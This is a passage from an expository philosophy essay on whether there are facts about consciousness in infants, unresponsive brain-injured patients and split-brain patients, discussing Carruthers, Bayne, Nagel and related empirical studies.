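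This shows that many scientists treat the question as factual, though they could all be wrong about that. Black adds that it would be surprising if consciousness were unique to humans, much as it would be surprising if the human immune system worked in a fundamentally different way from those of related mammals. Carruthers can agree, since he doesn't say that only humans are conscious. A shared mechanism would count against him only if that mechanism were enough for consciousness. To test that directly, scientists would need to study creatures that had the core mechanism without the other human systems, and those are the infants, patients and animals whose consciousness is in dispute.

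### What introspection may reveal

Dylan Black also argues that Carruthers's reasoning proves too much. He tries to settle which parts of the workspace matter by examining experience itself. He thinks experience as a whole reveals a good deal about what it does, though he accepts that a shade of red considered alone may reveal nothing.

Black's argument has three parts. First, experiences are usually about something. If you try to attend to your experience of an apple, you end up attending to the apple. According to nearly every theory of representation, a state can be about something only if it plays some role in the mind, and Black thinks that role must at least include being available to systems that pursue goals.

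Second, experience is unified. You experience the apple's colour, shape and smell as belonging to one thing with a position relative to your body, and you experience the present moment as following from the one before.

Third, experience often feels good or bad in ways that affect what we do, as hunger disposes us to look for food. Black considers two possible counterexamples. Hilary Putnam imagined "super-Spartans" who have trained themselves never to show pain, but Black replies that they still have urges that they must resist. Galen Strawson imagined creatures that experience the weather but cannot behave in any way. Black answers that their hopes and disappointments still affect their later thoughts, and would affect their behaviour if they could move. The same reply would apply to a completely paralysed patient.

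Black concludes that a conscious creature must have a unified, constantly updated map of itself and its surroundings, available to its decision-making systems. Nothing settled how much weight to give speech, planning and memory in the invented scores for the monkey, the child and the patient, but Black's proposal gives a reason to treat some consumer systems as more important than others. Decision-making matters more than speech or the ability to think about one's own thoughts. Babies and many animals could have the kind of map he describes.

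Black claims only that the map is necessary for consciousness, not that it is sufficient. If he is right, a creature without any such map is not conscious. But finding the map in a newborn would not show that the newborn is conscious, because a zombie newborn would have the same map. To conclude that a creature is conscious, Black relies on finding a mechanism that fits both his description and the evidence from conscious adults, and then inferring that consciousness is that mechanism.

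A deflationist can object that several mechanisms may fit equally well. A map available to decision-making could be a pattern of processing found in birds and machines, or the particular neural mechanism that produces the pattern in mammals. Black says that introspective knowledge would largely remove this problem. But we learn only about functions from introspection, so we cannot use it to choose between a function and the neurons that carry it out. Papineau says nothing can settle that choice for the silicon duplicate. The proposal is stronger against Carruthers, who asks which consumer systems matter.

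One could also reply that introspection shows adults what adult experience is like, but not what all experience must be like. A newborn's experience might be much less unified than an adult's, and a brief flash of pain might not belong to any map. Black could respond by requiring less unity, but unity and control over decisions both come in degrees, so he would then have to say how much is enough. He assumes for the sake of argument that consciousness has no degrees, but he also says that even a vague boundary between conscious and unconscious animals would be better than there being no facts about them.

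## Infants and unresponsive patients

Bayne and Shea hope that science can settle cases of consciousness that ordinary usage leaves open. Babies and patients with severe brain injuries are good test cases because researchers can look in their brains for mechanisms they have already studied in healthy adults. Carruthers and Papineau can accept whatever the researchers find, but they will ask why that mechanism, and not some other feature of a healthy adult's mind, makes a creature conscious.

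Most people who work on infant consciousness assume that there is an answer to find. *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2026) collected 247 replies from people at two conferences. Of these, 75 per cent said newborns were typically conscious and 9 per cent said they were not. The other 16 per cent chose "agnostic/other", the only option open to someone who thinks there is no fact. The most popular view, held by 44 per cent, was that consciousness begins in the womb at around 24 weeks or later. Only 6 per cent thought it begins around or after six months of age.

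### Evidence from infants

Babies cannot describe their experiences, and hardly any adults can remember being babies. Passos-Ferreira (2023), in *Are Infants Conscious?*, proposes that researchers first find out which behaviour and brain activity go with consciousness in adults, and look for principles that would explain the connection. They can then ask whether the same principles best explain what they observe in a baby. She concludes that newborns are conscious, but she does not rely on any one behaviour. A two-month-old who smiles at her mother may be consciously recognising her, but the smile alone does not show this, because adults do many intelligent things unconsciously.

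Her main example is pain. In nociception, the nervous system detects a harmful stimulus and can trigger a reflex through the spinal cord. This can happen without the person feeling anything unpleasant. Until the 1980s, many doctors thought newborns were capable only of nociception, and surgeons operated on them without anaesthetic. Passos-Ferreira (2026), in *Infant Consciousness*, says that evidence from behaviour and the brain has since convinced many experts that newborns do feel pain. Frohlich and Bayne (2024), in *Markers of consciousness in infants*, are more cautious. They know of no well-confirmed way to tell pain from nociception in a young infant and think researchers need a more general account of when consciousness begins.

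Kouider, Stahlhut and colleagues (2013), in *A neural marker of perceptual consciousness in infants*, adapted the masked-image experiments that support the workspace theory in adults. They showed faces of varying visibility to 80 infants aged 5, 12 and 15 months and recorded their electrical brain activity. When adults see a brief picture, a late response begins after about 300 milliseconds. This response increases sharply around the threshold of visibility rather than growing steadily as the picture becomes easier to see. All three groups of infants showed a late response with a similar threshold. In the five-month-olds it was weak and began after about 900 milliseconds, while in the older infants it lasted longer and began after about 750. Kouider had not expected to find the response at five months, according to Science News' *Disputed signs of consciousness seen in babies’ brains*.

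This looks like a slower version of ignition. But the babies could not report whether they saw the faces, so the experiment does not independently confirm that they began to see them consciously at the threshold. Researchers infer that they did from what happens in adults.

Frohlich and Bayne think it is unsafe to apply any single sign of consciousness from adults to infants, so they look for a cluster of signs that emerge at about the same age. One sign is a brain response to a break in a pattern of tones. Suppose a baby repeatedly hears three identical tones followed by a different one. The baby's brain reacts to the different tone, but it can do this without consciousness. If four identical tones then follow, they break the overall pattern even though none of the four stands out. Adults' brains generally produce a late response to this kind of break only when the adults are conscious,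 and researchers have recorded a similar response in newborns.

Another sign is the attentional blink. When two pictures appear in quick succession, people often miss the second because they are still attending to the first. The same procedure produces a blink of 200 milliseconds in adults and 1,200 milliseconds in five-month-olds. In the McGurk effect, someone who listens to "ba" while watching a mouth form "ga" hears "da" instead. Adults lose this illusion if an experimenter keeps them from being aware of the mouth.

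| Sign | Connection with consciousness in adults | Youngest infants who showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated activity in certain large brain networks | Returns as people recover consciousness after an anaesthetic | Newborns |
| Late response to a break in the overall pattern of tones | Generally occurs only in conscious people | Newborns |
| McGurk effect | Disappears when people do not consciously see the mouth | 4 to 5 months |
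| Late response to masked faces, with a threshold | Occurs when people report seeing the face | 5 months |
| Attentional blink | The second picture does not reach awareness | 3 to 5 months |

Frohlich and Bayne conclude that consciousness is likely to be in place by five months, if not earlier. The table supports this if the signs are reliable in infants. It does not show that the signs emerge together, because the ages range from birth to five months and partly reflect which babies researchers happened to test. Schwitzgebel would also expect signs to accumulate gradually if there were a period in which a child was borderline conscious.

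Other evidence points to a later start. Passos-Ferreira's 2026 article cites an experiment in which infants younger than about seven months did not show the usual masking effects. Supporters of recurrent processing theory think that consciousness requires feedback within the sensory areas of the brain, and that masking interrupts this feedback. On their theory, the result suggests that young babies lack this feedback and so may not see consciously. But the babies perceived pictures that masks hide from older people, and someone who did not already accept the theory would hardly take that as a sign that they lacked consciousness. The result is also hard to reconcile with Kouider's, since masks seem to have worked on his five-month-olds, although the pictures and masks may have differed.

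Higher-order theories also suggest that consciousness starts late, because they require thoughts about one's own mental states. In an experiment in *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants*, a masked face appeared briefly on one side of a screen, and infants then looked to one side and waited for it to return. When the face had been easy enough to see, their waiting time predicted whether they had looked the right way. Infants may therefore keep track of how reliable their perceptions are before they can talk. This is an early form of one of the consumer systems, though a baby could presumably do it without being able to think of an experience as "a state like this".

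Researchers agree even less about the foetus. Reissland (2026), in *Can We Talk About Fetal Consciousness?*, describes the research as frequently inconsistent but thinks foetuses' movements and facial expressions point to elements of conscious states, not just reflexes. *When does consciousness arise?* presents a brainstem-based theory in which consciousness develops along a continuum and most likely originates in the third trimester.

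A continuum could mean that a foetus's first experiences are definite but very simple, or that for some weeks it is unsettled whether the foetus has any experiences. Brain recordings showing a gradual change would be compatible with either. *Consciousness in the cradle* (2023), by Bayne, Frohlich and three colleagues, reviews when experience begins and what form it first takes. According to Trinity College Dublin's summary of the review, *New research sheds fresh light on mystery of infant consciousness*, babies are aware of fewer things at once than adults and may take longer to grasp what is in front of them.

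### Coma, the vegetative state and the minimally conscious state

After a severe brain injury, a person in a coma does not wake up or respond. A person in a vegetative state, which doctors also call unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, is awake at times but shows no sign of awareness. A person in a minimally conscious state shows slight or inconsistent signs of awareness. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) uses a common division of minimally conscious patients into "minus" and "plus". "Minus" patients may follow a moving object with their eyes but do not respond to commands. "Plus" patients can follow a command or say something intelligible.

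Doctors diagnose a patient as "minimally conscious" when the patient shows limited but recognisable evidence of awareness, which does not mean that the patient is borderline conscious. *From detection to decision* (Wang, Xue and Di, 2026) reports that some patients show signs of consciousness at one time of day and none at another, but these patients may still be definitely conscious or definitely unconscious at each moment. The paper also cites studies in which doctors misdiagnosed nearly 40 per cent of patients, partly because some patients are aware but cannot move, speak or understand speech well enough to show it.

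### Patients who follow commands without moving

Early research on hidden awareness includes a 2005 study, described in *Can she hear me?*, in which minimally conscious patients listened to speech and their brains responded much as healthy people's do. Hearing speech takes no deliberate effort, so this did not show that they were following instructions. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues asked a woman in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis and then walking around her home. These tasks activate different brain areas in healthy people, and her brain activity was like theirs. According to *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients*, the first large study suggested that about 10 per cent of vegetative patients could reliably do this. Doctors now say such patients have cognitive motor dissociation.

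Bodien and colleagues combined results from six centres on 353 adults, half of whom had been injured more than about eight months earlier. The centres gave instructions such as "imagine opening and closing your hand" and recorded brain activity with functional MRI, EEG (electrodes on the scalp) or both. Of the 241 patients who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25 per cent) responded on at least one test. Nearly half of these had a bedside diagnosis of coma or vegetative state, and the rest were in a minimally conscious state minus.

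The tests also missed most of the patients who could visibly follow commands or speak, as only 43 of these 112 patients (38 per cent) responded on MRI or EEG. To pass, a patient has to understand the instruction, remember it and keep performing the task for several minutes, which is probably harder than squeezing a doctor's hand once. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a patient is not conscious. The proportion of unresponsive patients who passed also varied from 2 to 45 per cent between centres, which differed in their methods and the kinds of patient they tested.

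False alarms are a problem too. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) ran ten published EEG analyses on recordings from patients who had not been asked to do anything. Three of the analyses still gave positive results for 14 to 23 per cent of patients, and the other seven for 0 to 7 per cent. With one analysis, the share of patients with at least one positive result rose from 14 per cent after one run to 63 per cent after seven. The three analyses also detected people who really were performing a task, and a statistical correction to one of them reduced its false alarms from 23 per cent to 1 per cent in a new group of patients.

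Even a fairly low rate of false alarms matters when few patients can follow commands. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of 100 unresponsive patients can do so, and that a test detects 8 of them, or 40 per cent. If the test also gives false alarms for 5 per cent of the other 80 patients, there are 4 false alarms, and a third of the positive results are wrong. If the false alarm rate is 23 per cent, there are about 18, and more than two thirds of the positive results are wrong. The six centres chose methods intended to keep false alarms rare, and nobody has shown that false alarms account for much of the 25 per cent, but that figure is probably best treated as approximate.

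Researchers are developing other ways to detect hidden awareness. *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool* reviews tests that use near-infrared light, including one that identified covert awareness in 7 of 50 patients who had shown no signs of it. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (2026) describes unresponsive patients who controlled a computer tone with their brain activity. If such devices eventually let patients answer questions, doctors could learn much more about what patients are thinking than they can from a response to a single command.

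### Hidden minds and partly working minds

A patient who can imagine playing tennis for several minutes when asked has language, attention, short-term memory and some control over her thoughts. If her doctors think she is unconscious, there is something they don't know, because her paralysis prevents her from showing it. Locked-in syndrome is an even clearer example, because people with it are almost completely paralysed but can think normally. Carruthers and Papineau can both say that such a person is definitely conscious. Wang and colleagues warn that following commands mentally is not direct evidence of experience. But a deflationist who knew that all of the person's other abilities were intact would think there was nothing more to find out.

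If there is no fact about whether some patients are conscious, they are more likely to be people whose minds work only in part. An example would be a man who follows a mirror with his eyes and turns towards his wife's voice, but cannot keep an instruction in mind, plan anything or think about his own states. He is not paralysed, and he has no richer mental life hidden from his doctors. On Carruthers's view, the doctors could learn everything his brain does and still not learn whether he is conscious, because there would be no fact about that.

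These two kinds of patient may look the same at the bedside, and current tests do not separate them well. A genuine positive result reveals abilities that nobody knew the patient had. But a negative result does not show that the patient's mind works only in part, since most patients who visibly follow commands also fail. Some of the 75 per cent of unresponsive patients who failed may be conscious and others definitely unconscious, so failing the test does not make them cases in which there is no fact. An injury can also take away movement and several mental abilities at once, so a patient may have a mind that is both hidden and incomplete.

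*Leveraging meaning-induced neural dynamics to detect covert cognition via EEG* describes a test that could be more informative about partial recovery. Researchers recorded EEG while two adolescents who had survived severe brain injuries listened to a story, and found responses to both its sounds and its meaning. Patients do not have to remember and carry out instructions, and the test's developers hope it will lead to graded assessments. Carruthers would welcome such grades, as long as nobody claimed to have discovered the grade at which consciousness begins.

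Black thinks a good theory should do more for these patients. He reports that Dehaene considers helping doctors distinguish the vegetative state, minimal awareness and locked-in syndrome a critical test of any theory. Black argues that Carruthers's version of the workspace theory fails this test. That seems too strong for locked-in patients, since Carruthers can classify them as conscious. Carruthers doesn't answer whether the man who follows the mirror is conscious, but this is a fault only if the question has an answer.

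### An infant with ignition but no speech

In *The Negative Semantic Argument*, Carruthers says that broadcasting in humans is all-or-nothing, like consciousness, and he counts this match in his theory's favour. The infants in Kouider's study are human too, and their brains also responded with a threshold. This seems to give Carruthers a reason to say there is a fact about whether the infants saw the faces consciously.

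Carruthers can reply, as he could about a monkey, that an abrupt spread of information is not enough, because a five-month-old does not yet have systems for speech or reflection for the information to reach. The baby's response is also slow and weak, so it only partly resembles adult ignition. He can therefore maintain that no fact settles whether the baby's state is enough like an adult's.

The experiment would still give him one definite result. When a face appears too briefly to cause the late response, the information presumably stays in a few parts of the baby's brain, as it does when adults fail to see a masked picture. If consciousness requires global broadcasting, the baby is definitely not conscious of that face. When a face appears long enough to cause the late response, there would be no fact about whether the baby is conscious of it, whereas an adult whose brain responded that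 way would be conscious of the face.

This is consistent, but it weakens the argument from the match between ignition and consciousness. If ignition can occur in a baby when there is no fact about whether the baby is conscious, then ignition alone cannot explain why there is such a fact about adults. Carruthers has to add that adults have the complete set of consumer systems, which is true only because he has made adults the standard.

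Kouider and colleagues interpret their results as showing a mechanism that is already present in infancy and gradually speeds up. A realist can say that this mechanism makes adults conscious, so babies who have it are conscious too. Carruthers can accept that babies and adults share the mechanism but deny that it is enough for consciousness, and the experiment does not show that it is.

Evidence can settle more on Papineau's view. Suppose further experiments showed that one-year-olds have thoughts about their own mental states. They would then have every property in the simplified list of what "conscious" might refer to, so they would definitely be conscious. A newborn's case might remain unsettled. Researchers would have discovered that one-year-olds have more of the relevant properties than people had thought, without changing the meaning of the word.

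### Patients who recover and remember

Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of 3,290 patients in which many were still recovering consciousness well after the first year. Suppose one such patient says she remembers lying in bed, listening to her sister read aloud and wishing she could answer. If she can also retell the story, and nobody has told it to her since, that is good evidence she was following it and thinking about her situation. She was conscious before she could tell anyone, and her testimony let others find out.

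The case is harder if her mind was only partly working at the time. Suppose she could not reflect or keep anything in mind, and now remembers only her sister's voice. Carruthers could say that her brain stored information about the voice, which her recovered mind now recalls as though it had been a conscious experience. People can learn things unconsciously, so the memory does not rule this out. As with Dennett and Kinsbourne's moving spot, even an entirely sincere report of a memory may not settle what the person was conscious of earlier.

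Recovery also resembles Carruthers's counterfactual test. He had to imagine a monkey acquiring the human ability to think about its own states, but this patient has regained that ability, and she judges that her earlier state was like her present ones. Carruthers could answer that she is judging a memory in her recovered mind, not the earlier state itself. That seems right. Her condition on a particular afternoon should not depend on whether she later recovers. If another patient was in exactly the same condition that afternoon and died that night, then either both were conscious, neither was, or there was no fact about either.

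Lacking memories of a period doesn't settle whether someone was conscious then, and neither does having them. Infants cannot retain memories of particular events for long, as Passos-Ferreira points out, so nearly everyone forgets infancy whether or not they were conscious then. Babies therefore cannot later report on that time, as some recovered patients can report on theirs.

### Whether being human makes a difference

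Many people who doubt that there is a fact about whether octopuses are conscious are sure that there is one about newborns. Being human is not enough to justify this difference, since someone in a deep coma is also human and may have no experiences.

On Papineau's view, it matters that humans share a type of brain. If a baby's brain performs the relevant function with the same kind of neurons as an adult's, the baby is conscious whether "conscious" refers to the function or to the neurons. So a deflationist has a principled reason to think the case for a fact about consciousness is stronger for babies than for octopuses and machines.

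Babies do not have this advantage over every animal. Other mammals may share the relevant type of neuron, and some do better than babies on the consumer systems. Passos-Ferreira notes that experimenters can train monkeys to touch a picture when they see it and press a key when they do not, but newborns cannot do either. Anyone who says that a monkey's consciousness is unsettled because it lacks speech and reflection cannot overlook the same lack in a newborn. The survey respondents did not put newborns in a special class either, since 92 per cent thought that at least some cats were conscious and 74 per cent thought the same of fish. The figure for newborns is not strictly comparable, because that question was about typical babies.

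It does not help much that most newborns will grow into adults with all the consumer systems, because so will many fertilised eggs, and few people conclude that the eggs are conscious. Development is more useful as evidence that babies share the mechanism behind adult experience, as Bayne and Shea's approach suggests. Similarly, if the undamaged parts of a patient's brain were enough to produce her experiences before the accident, they may still do so. But it is hard to know whether they were enough, because they always worked together with the parts she has since lost. Patients who recover can also report whether they were conscious, which animals cannot, but these reports too are only evidence.

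### Extending tests from adults to others

*Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* points out that most consciousness research has studied neurotypical adults and relied mainly on their reports. The centres in Bodien's study first tried their tests on small groups of healthy volunteers, 70 to 100 per cent of whom gave the expected response. They then tested patients, whose brains had once worked much as the volunteers' did. Researchers can't give babies instructions, so they look for responses such as surprise at a change in a pattern of tones. Those who study animals can use some of the same signs, but often in brains less like an adult human's.

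Passos-Ferreira says that the evidence is even more indirect for machines. A very short computer program could detect that four identical tones had broken a pattern, and hardly anyone would take this as a sign that the program was conscious. The response is informative in humans because researchers know from other evidence that unconscious people seldom produce it, but they have no comparable evidence about programs. To apply the test to an AI system, they would have to look for the mechanism behind the human response and decide how closely the system's mechanism had to match it. Among the people surveyed, 6 per cent thought that some current AI systems were conscious, and 39 per cent thought that some future ones would be.

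A deflationist says all these tests measure only how similar a creature is to healthy adults. Healthy adults have both global broadcasting and the ability to reflect on their own states, so experiments on them cannot show whether a newborn with broadcasting but no reflection is conscious.

Realists can reply that scientists often extend measurements beyond the cases they started with. People first judged temperature by touch, and physicists now measure temperatures that nobody could survive touching. They can do this because different kinds of thermometer agree and one underlying property explains why. Tests of consciousness do not yet agree nearly as well. When Bodien and colleagues compared MRI and EEG results, agreement was barely better than chance, scoring between 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tests could disagree even if there is a single property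 to measure, because patients' awareness fluctuates and the tests may be inaccurate. But if much better tests of the same patients still disagreed, it would be harder to believe that they were all measuring one thing.

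## Split brains

Disputes about people with split brains usually concern how many subjects of experience there are in one head, and only sometimes whether one half of the brain supports any experience at all. There might be no fact about the number of subjects even if there were a fact about every experience.

### The operation and the key-ring experiment

The corpus callosum is the largest bundle of fibres in the human brain, and it mostly connects matching areas of the two cerebral hemispheres. Epileptic seizures often begin in one hemisphere and spread to the other. Surgeons hoped that cutting the bundle would confine a seizure to one side, so that patients might stay conscious and not collapse. As Schechter (2018) recounts in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, the first patients, around 1940, seemed almost unaffected. The surgeon had probably not cut the whole bundle, and nobody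 had worked out how to test the effects. A second series of operations began in 1962, and this time researchers found a way to give each hemisphere different information.

When a person looks at a fixed point, the right hemisphere receives whatever appears to the left of it, and the left hemisphere receives whatever appears to the right. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left also mainly controls speech. In *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, Tim Bayne (2008) describes what happens when an experimenter briefly shows a patient the word "key-ring", with "key" to the left of the point and "ring" to the right.

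1. "Key" goes to the right hemisphere and "ring" to the left, and the severed bundle can no longer carry either word across.
2. The experimenter asks the patient what she saw, and she says "ring".
3. With her left hand, she picks out a picture of a key and ignores pictures of a ring and a key-ring.
4. Her right hand can respond to "ring" but not to "key".
5. Nothing she says or does suggests that she has read "key-ring".

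The philosopher Thomas Nagel discusses a similar experiment in *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness* (1971). The experimenter shows the word "pencil" on one side and "toothbrush" on the other, and the patient feels for the objects behind a screen with both hands. Each hand picks up and discards the object the other is searching for.

Such conflicts are rare in everyday life. Split-brain patients can drive and hold jobs, and early researchers remarked on how ordinary the patients seemed in company. Any account of how many subjects there are in a split-brain patient has to explain both the experiments and the ordinary behaviour.

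### Whether each hemisphere is conscious

Some early theorists thought that only the left hemisphere was conscious, because only it could talk. Bayne replies that some patients can produce speech from either hemisphere, and that if speech were necessary for consciousness, young children and people who have lost their language would not be conscious. Carruthers would not find the second point persuasive, because he denies that there is a fact about whether young children are conscious. Bayne also points out that the right hemisphere can guide behaviour far more complex than anything we otherwise attribute to unconscious processes. In one study, patients' emotional reactions to pictures shown only to the right hemisphere were about as rich as their reactions to pictures shown to the left.

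*Counting subjects* (Gottlieb and Fischer, 2024) sets out another argument, from Elizabeth Schechter. Some people are still conscious after losing a whole hemisphere to surgery. Everything in a split-brain patient except her left hemisphere is just like a person who has lost the left hemisphere this way. If such a person is conscious, then that part of the patient is enough for consciousness too.

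This is a good argument that the right hemisphere can support experience, but it does not show that the patient is two subjects. In 1844 a writer named Wigan argued that everyone has two minds, partly because people could lose almost an entire hemisphere and carry on reasonably well. That doesn't follow, just as cutting a bar magnet in half produces two magnets but doesn't show that there were two before the cut. Schechter accepts that the same objection applies to split brains. When both hemispheres are present, they may interact so closely that they belong to one subject, and only a study of how they interact can show whether they do.

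A more drastic operation raises the question of whether a disconnected hemisphere has any experience at all. In some children with severe epilepsy, surgeons disconnect the diseased hemisphere from the other one and from the lower parts of the brain, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. It then receives no sensory information and controls no movement. In 2025 Michele Colombo and colleagues reported brain recordings from ten such children. While the children were awake, the isolated cortex produced slow waves like those of deep sleep, and still did so long after the operation.

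These waves suggest, but don't prove, that the isolated cortex is not conscious. They are not evidence against experience in a split-brain patient's right hemisphere, which keeps its connections to the lower brain and the body. If an isolated hemisphere did show the activity of a waking brain, nobody could ask it anything or watch it act. Realists would think there was a fact about whether it was conscious, even if nobody could discover it. On Carruthers's view, there might be no fact, because the hemisphere could broadcast information to some of the usual consumer systems but not to others.

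### Nagel's five hypotheses

Nagel considers five accounts of how many minds a split-brain patient has, and he rejects them all.

| Hypothesis | Nagel's objection |
|---|---|
| One mind, in the left hemisphere, while the right works like an automaton | The right hemisphere guides behaviour that is too intelligent and purposeful |
| One mind in the left hemisphere, plus conscious states in the right that belong to no mind | Those states fit together too well to be stray |
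| Two minds, only one of which can talk | The patient behaves like one person in everyday life |
| One mind that contains the experiences of both hemispheres | We cannot understand how one subject could have both sets of experiences and be unable to compare them |
| One mind normally, but two during experiments | Nothing happens to the brain during an experiment that would create a second mind |

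He concludes that no whole number of minds fits these patients. He means that the ordinary practice of counting minds doesn't work for them, not that the number is a fraction. According to *Split Brains*, the philosopher Derek Parfit came to a similar conclusion.

This conclusion depends on the five objections, and some are weaker than others. The objection to two minds is perhaps the weakest, since two minds that share a body, a past and most of their surroundings might cooperate well enough to pass for one. Nagel's elimination also assumes that the true account must make sense to us, but the patient might have one mind even if we can't understand how it could be so divided.

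Nagel then extends his argument from the patients to everyone else. He writes that "the idea of a single person, a single subject of experience and action" is in difficulty. This step can be set out as follows, though the final line is stronger than he needs.

1. No whole number of minds fits a split-brain patient, because the patient's mental processes work together in some ways and not in others.
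2. An ordinary person's mind is unified only because the same kinds of process work together more fully.
3. So the unity of an ordinary mind is not absolute, and does not come from a single subject that lies behind the processes.
4. So there is no fact about how many minds an ordinary person has.

The third line follows from the second. For anyone who thinks the mind depends on the brain, the second is a reasonable explanation of why cutting fibres has the effects it does. It does not follow from the first alone, because someone who believes in souls could say that the patient's soul stays with one hemisphere and that we do not know which.

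The fourth line does not follow. Two villages may grow towards each other until nobody can say whether they are one village or two, but a village with ten miles of fields around it is still one village. If a mind is single when its parts work together closely enough, ordinary people may be far from the unclear cases. Nagel's argument changes our view of what makes an ordinary mind unified, but it could still be definitely true that each of us has a single mind. To show otherwise, he would need evidence that ordinary minds are divided too.

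There is a little such evidence. In *What is Relevant to the Unity of Consciousness?* (1994), the psychologist Anthony Marcel describes an experiment in which ten ordinary people watched for a light that was barely bright enough to see. On each trial, they had to use a wink, a button press and speech to report as quickly as possible whether they had seen it. The three reports sometimes disagreed. In the later trials, people winked "yes" to 77.5 per cent of the lights but said "yes" to only 57.5 per cent, and they also gave fewer false alarms by winking. They noticed the contradictions only when they could respond at leisure. When Marcel asked them to guess instead of report, the three kinds of response were about equally accurate.

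Marcel suggests that each way of reporting may draw on a separate awareness of the same visual experience. If so, awareness of one's own experience can split even in a healthy brain. But the light was barely visible and people had to respond quickly, so the experiment hardly shows that there is no fact about how many minds they had. At most, it shows that there may be no fact about whether they were aware of the light at a given moment. This is closer to Dennett and Kinsbourne's conclusion about the moving spot than to Nagel's about split brains.

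### Two minds, one person

Schechter argues that each hemisphere of a split-brain patient is associated with its own conscious mind, capable of its own thoughts and intentions, a hypothesis Nagel found hard to reconcile with everyday life. But she argues that the patient is still one person, partly because the patient has a single body and does not think of herself as two. Neither mind recognises the other as someone else, so each takes the whole human being to be "I".

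Bayne doubts that there are two separate streams of experience, because the hemispheres share too much. Most patients cannot compare the colour or shape of things on opposite sides of the point they are looking at, but they can compare size and movement. One patient, N.G., could match a pattern in her left hand with one on her right, but not a pattern in her right hand with one on her left. Another, L.B., could name things shown to his right hemisphere but could not compare them with things shown to his left. The operation does not seem to have divided one workspace neatly into two.

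Those who think split-brain patients have two streams of consciousness often explain why the patients normally act as one person by saying that both hemispheres see and hear much the same things and so have duplicate experiences. Bayne objects that the two streams would still differ in thoughts, moods and intentions, and that people with different aims can respond differently to the same sight, so we would expect more conflict than there is. Schechter can reply that the two minds have learned to work together and still share the lower parts of the brain, which are involved in emotion and movement. But the more they share, the less clear it is why they count as two.

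### One stream that switches

Bayne prefers an account in which the patient has a single stream of experience that moves between the hemispheres as her attention shifts. She is conscious only of "ring" when she answers aloud, and only of "key" when she reaches with her left hand. She is never conscious of both at once, so there is never more than one subject.

His main evidence comes from experiments by Jerre Levy and colleagues, who joined the left half of one picture to the right half of another. Patients nearly always responded to just one half. The hemisphere that did not respond showed no sign of having seen anything, and no words or facial expressions suggested that it disagreed with the answer. Experimenters could often change which half the patient responded to by asking for a different kind of response. Colwyn Trevarthen studied a patient who said that an object on his right vanished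 the moment he began to move his left hand, a case Susan Hurley (1994) discusses in *Unity and Objectivity*.

If experience moves from one side of the brain to the other, we might expect patients to notice, but they rarely say that they do. Bayne compares them to people who ignore everything on their left because of damage to one side of the brain. When researchers asked such patients to imagine standing in a square in Milan, they described only the buildings on their right. When they then imagined standing at the opposite end, they described the buildings they had just left out, and they were not troubled by the inconsistency. An injury that disturbs a person's experience can also keep them from noticing the change.

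The account is less convincing when the two hands search for different objects at the same time. It can explain this only if attention switches very quickly or one hand searches without conscious guidance. Better measurements of timing could help decide between these. But if Bayne is right, there is exactly one subject throughout, so the split brain is not a case of indeterminacy.

### Partial unity

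A third possibility is that the patient's experiences are only partly unified. Two experiences are unified if there is something it is like to have them together, as when someone tastes coffee while hearing music. We normally assume that if one experience is unified with a second, and the second with a third, then the first is unified with the third, but on the partial unity view it may not be.

Lockwood's *Issues of Unity and Objectivity* (1994) gives the example of an experimenter who shows a mildly pornographic picture to a patient's right hemisphere. The patient becomes embarrassed but cannot say why. The embarrassment seems to arise in the lower brain, which the operation leaves whole. So a single feeling of embarrassment may be unified with both the sight of the picture and the patient's puzzled thoughts, even though the sight and the thoughts are not unified with each other.

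Lockwood came to this idea by imagining that a surgeon cut his corpus callosum one fibre at a time while he was awake. If he began with one stream of experience and ended with two, it seemed unlikely that cutting a single fibre made the difference. If links between experiences could break one by one, the change would be gradual. He says he has no clear conception of what such a state would be like, unless it is like being his own absent-minded self, "only more so", and he admits that he is not sure the idea makes sense.

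Bayne agrees that partial unity fits the experiments better than two separate streams. He rejects it mainly because he finds it inconceivable, not just hard to imagine. As with borderline consciousness, one can reply that we are bound to fail if we try to picture divided experiences in a single undivided act of imagination.

Hurley develops the view from experiments by Justine Sergent, who showed one digit to each hemisphere. Three patients could not say whether the two digits were the same, but could say which was higher. This is odd, because if 7 is higher than 6, they can't be the same number. Hurley imagines a patient in whom all this information is conscious. The sight of the 6 and the sight of the 7 are each unified with the awareness that the right-hand number is higher, but not with each other.

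The experiments are doubtful. Marcel reports that Seymour, Reuter-Lorenz and Gazzaniga could not repeat the result, and that they found a way for patients to get the higher-or-lower question right without any exchange between the hemispheres. Suppose the two digits are always different and run from 1 to 9, and a patient sees only one of them. If it is below 5, she guesses that the other is higher, and if it is above 5, lower. When she sees a 2, her guess is right for seven of the eight other digits. Averaged over all nine digits, she is right about 78 per cent of the time. When Gazzaniga's group chose digits that made this strategy useless, their patients did no better than chance.

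Hurley's philosophical point does not depend on the data, because her patient is hypothetical. She asks what makes it true that the two sides share one awareness that the right-hand number is higher, rather than each having its own exactly similar awareness. If they share one, the patient's experience is partly unified; otherwise, the patient has two complete streams that happen to match. The patient could not tell which by introspection, since everything would seem the same either way. Hurley argues that if anything settles the matter, it must be something outside experience, such as a fact about the brain. She allows that in some cases nothing may settle it, and then there would be no fact about how many streams there were or whether they overlapped.

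### Pinto's two patients and a few surviving fibres

The Psychologist points out that much of the older evidence for two minds consisted of descriptions of what patients did. So Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients systematically over several years, and reported the results in *Split brain* (2017). Scans confirmed that surgeons had cut the corpus callosum completely in both. The researchers showed things on either side of the point where the patients fixed their gaze, and asked them to respond with the left hand, the right hand or speech.

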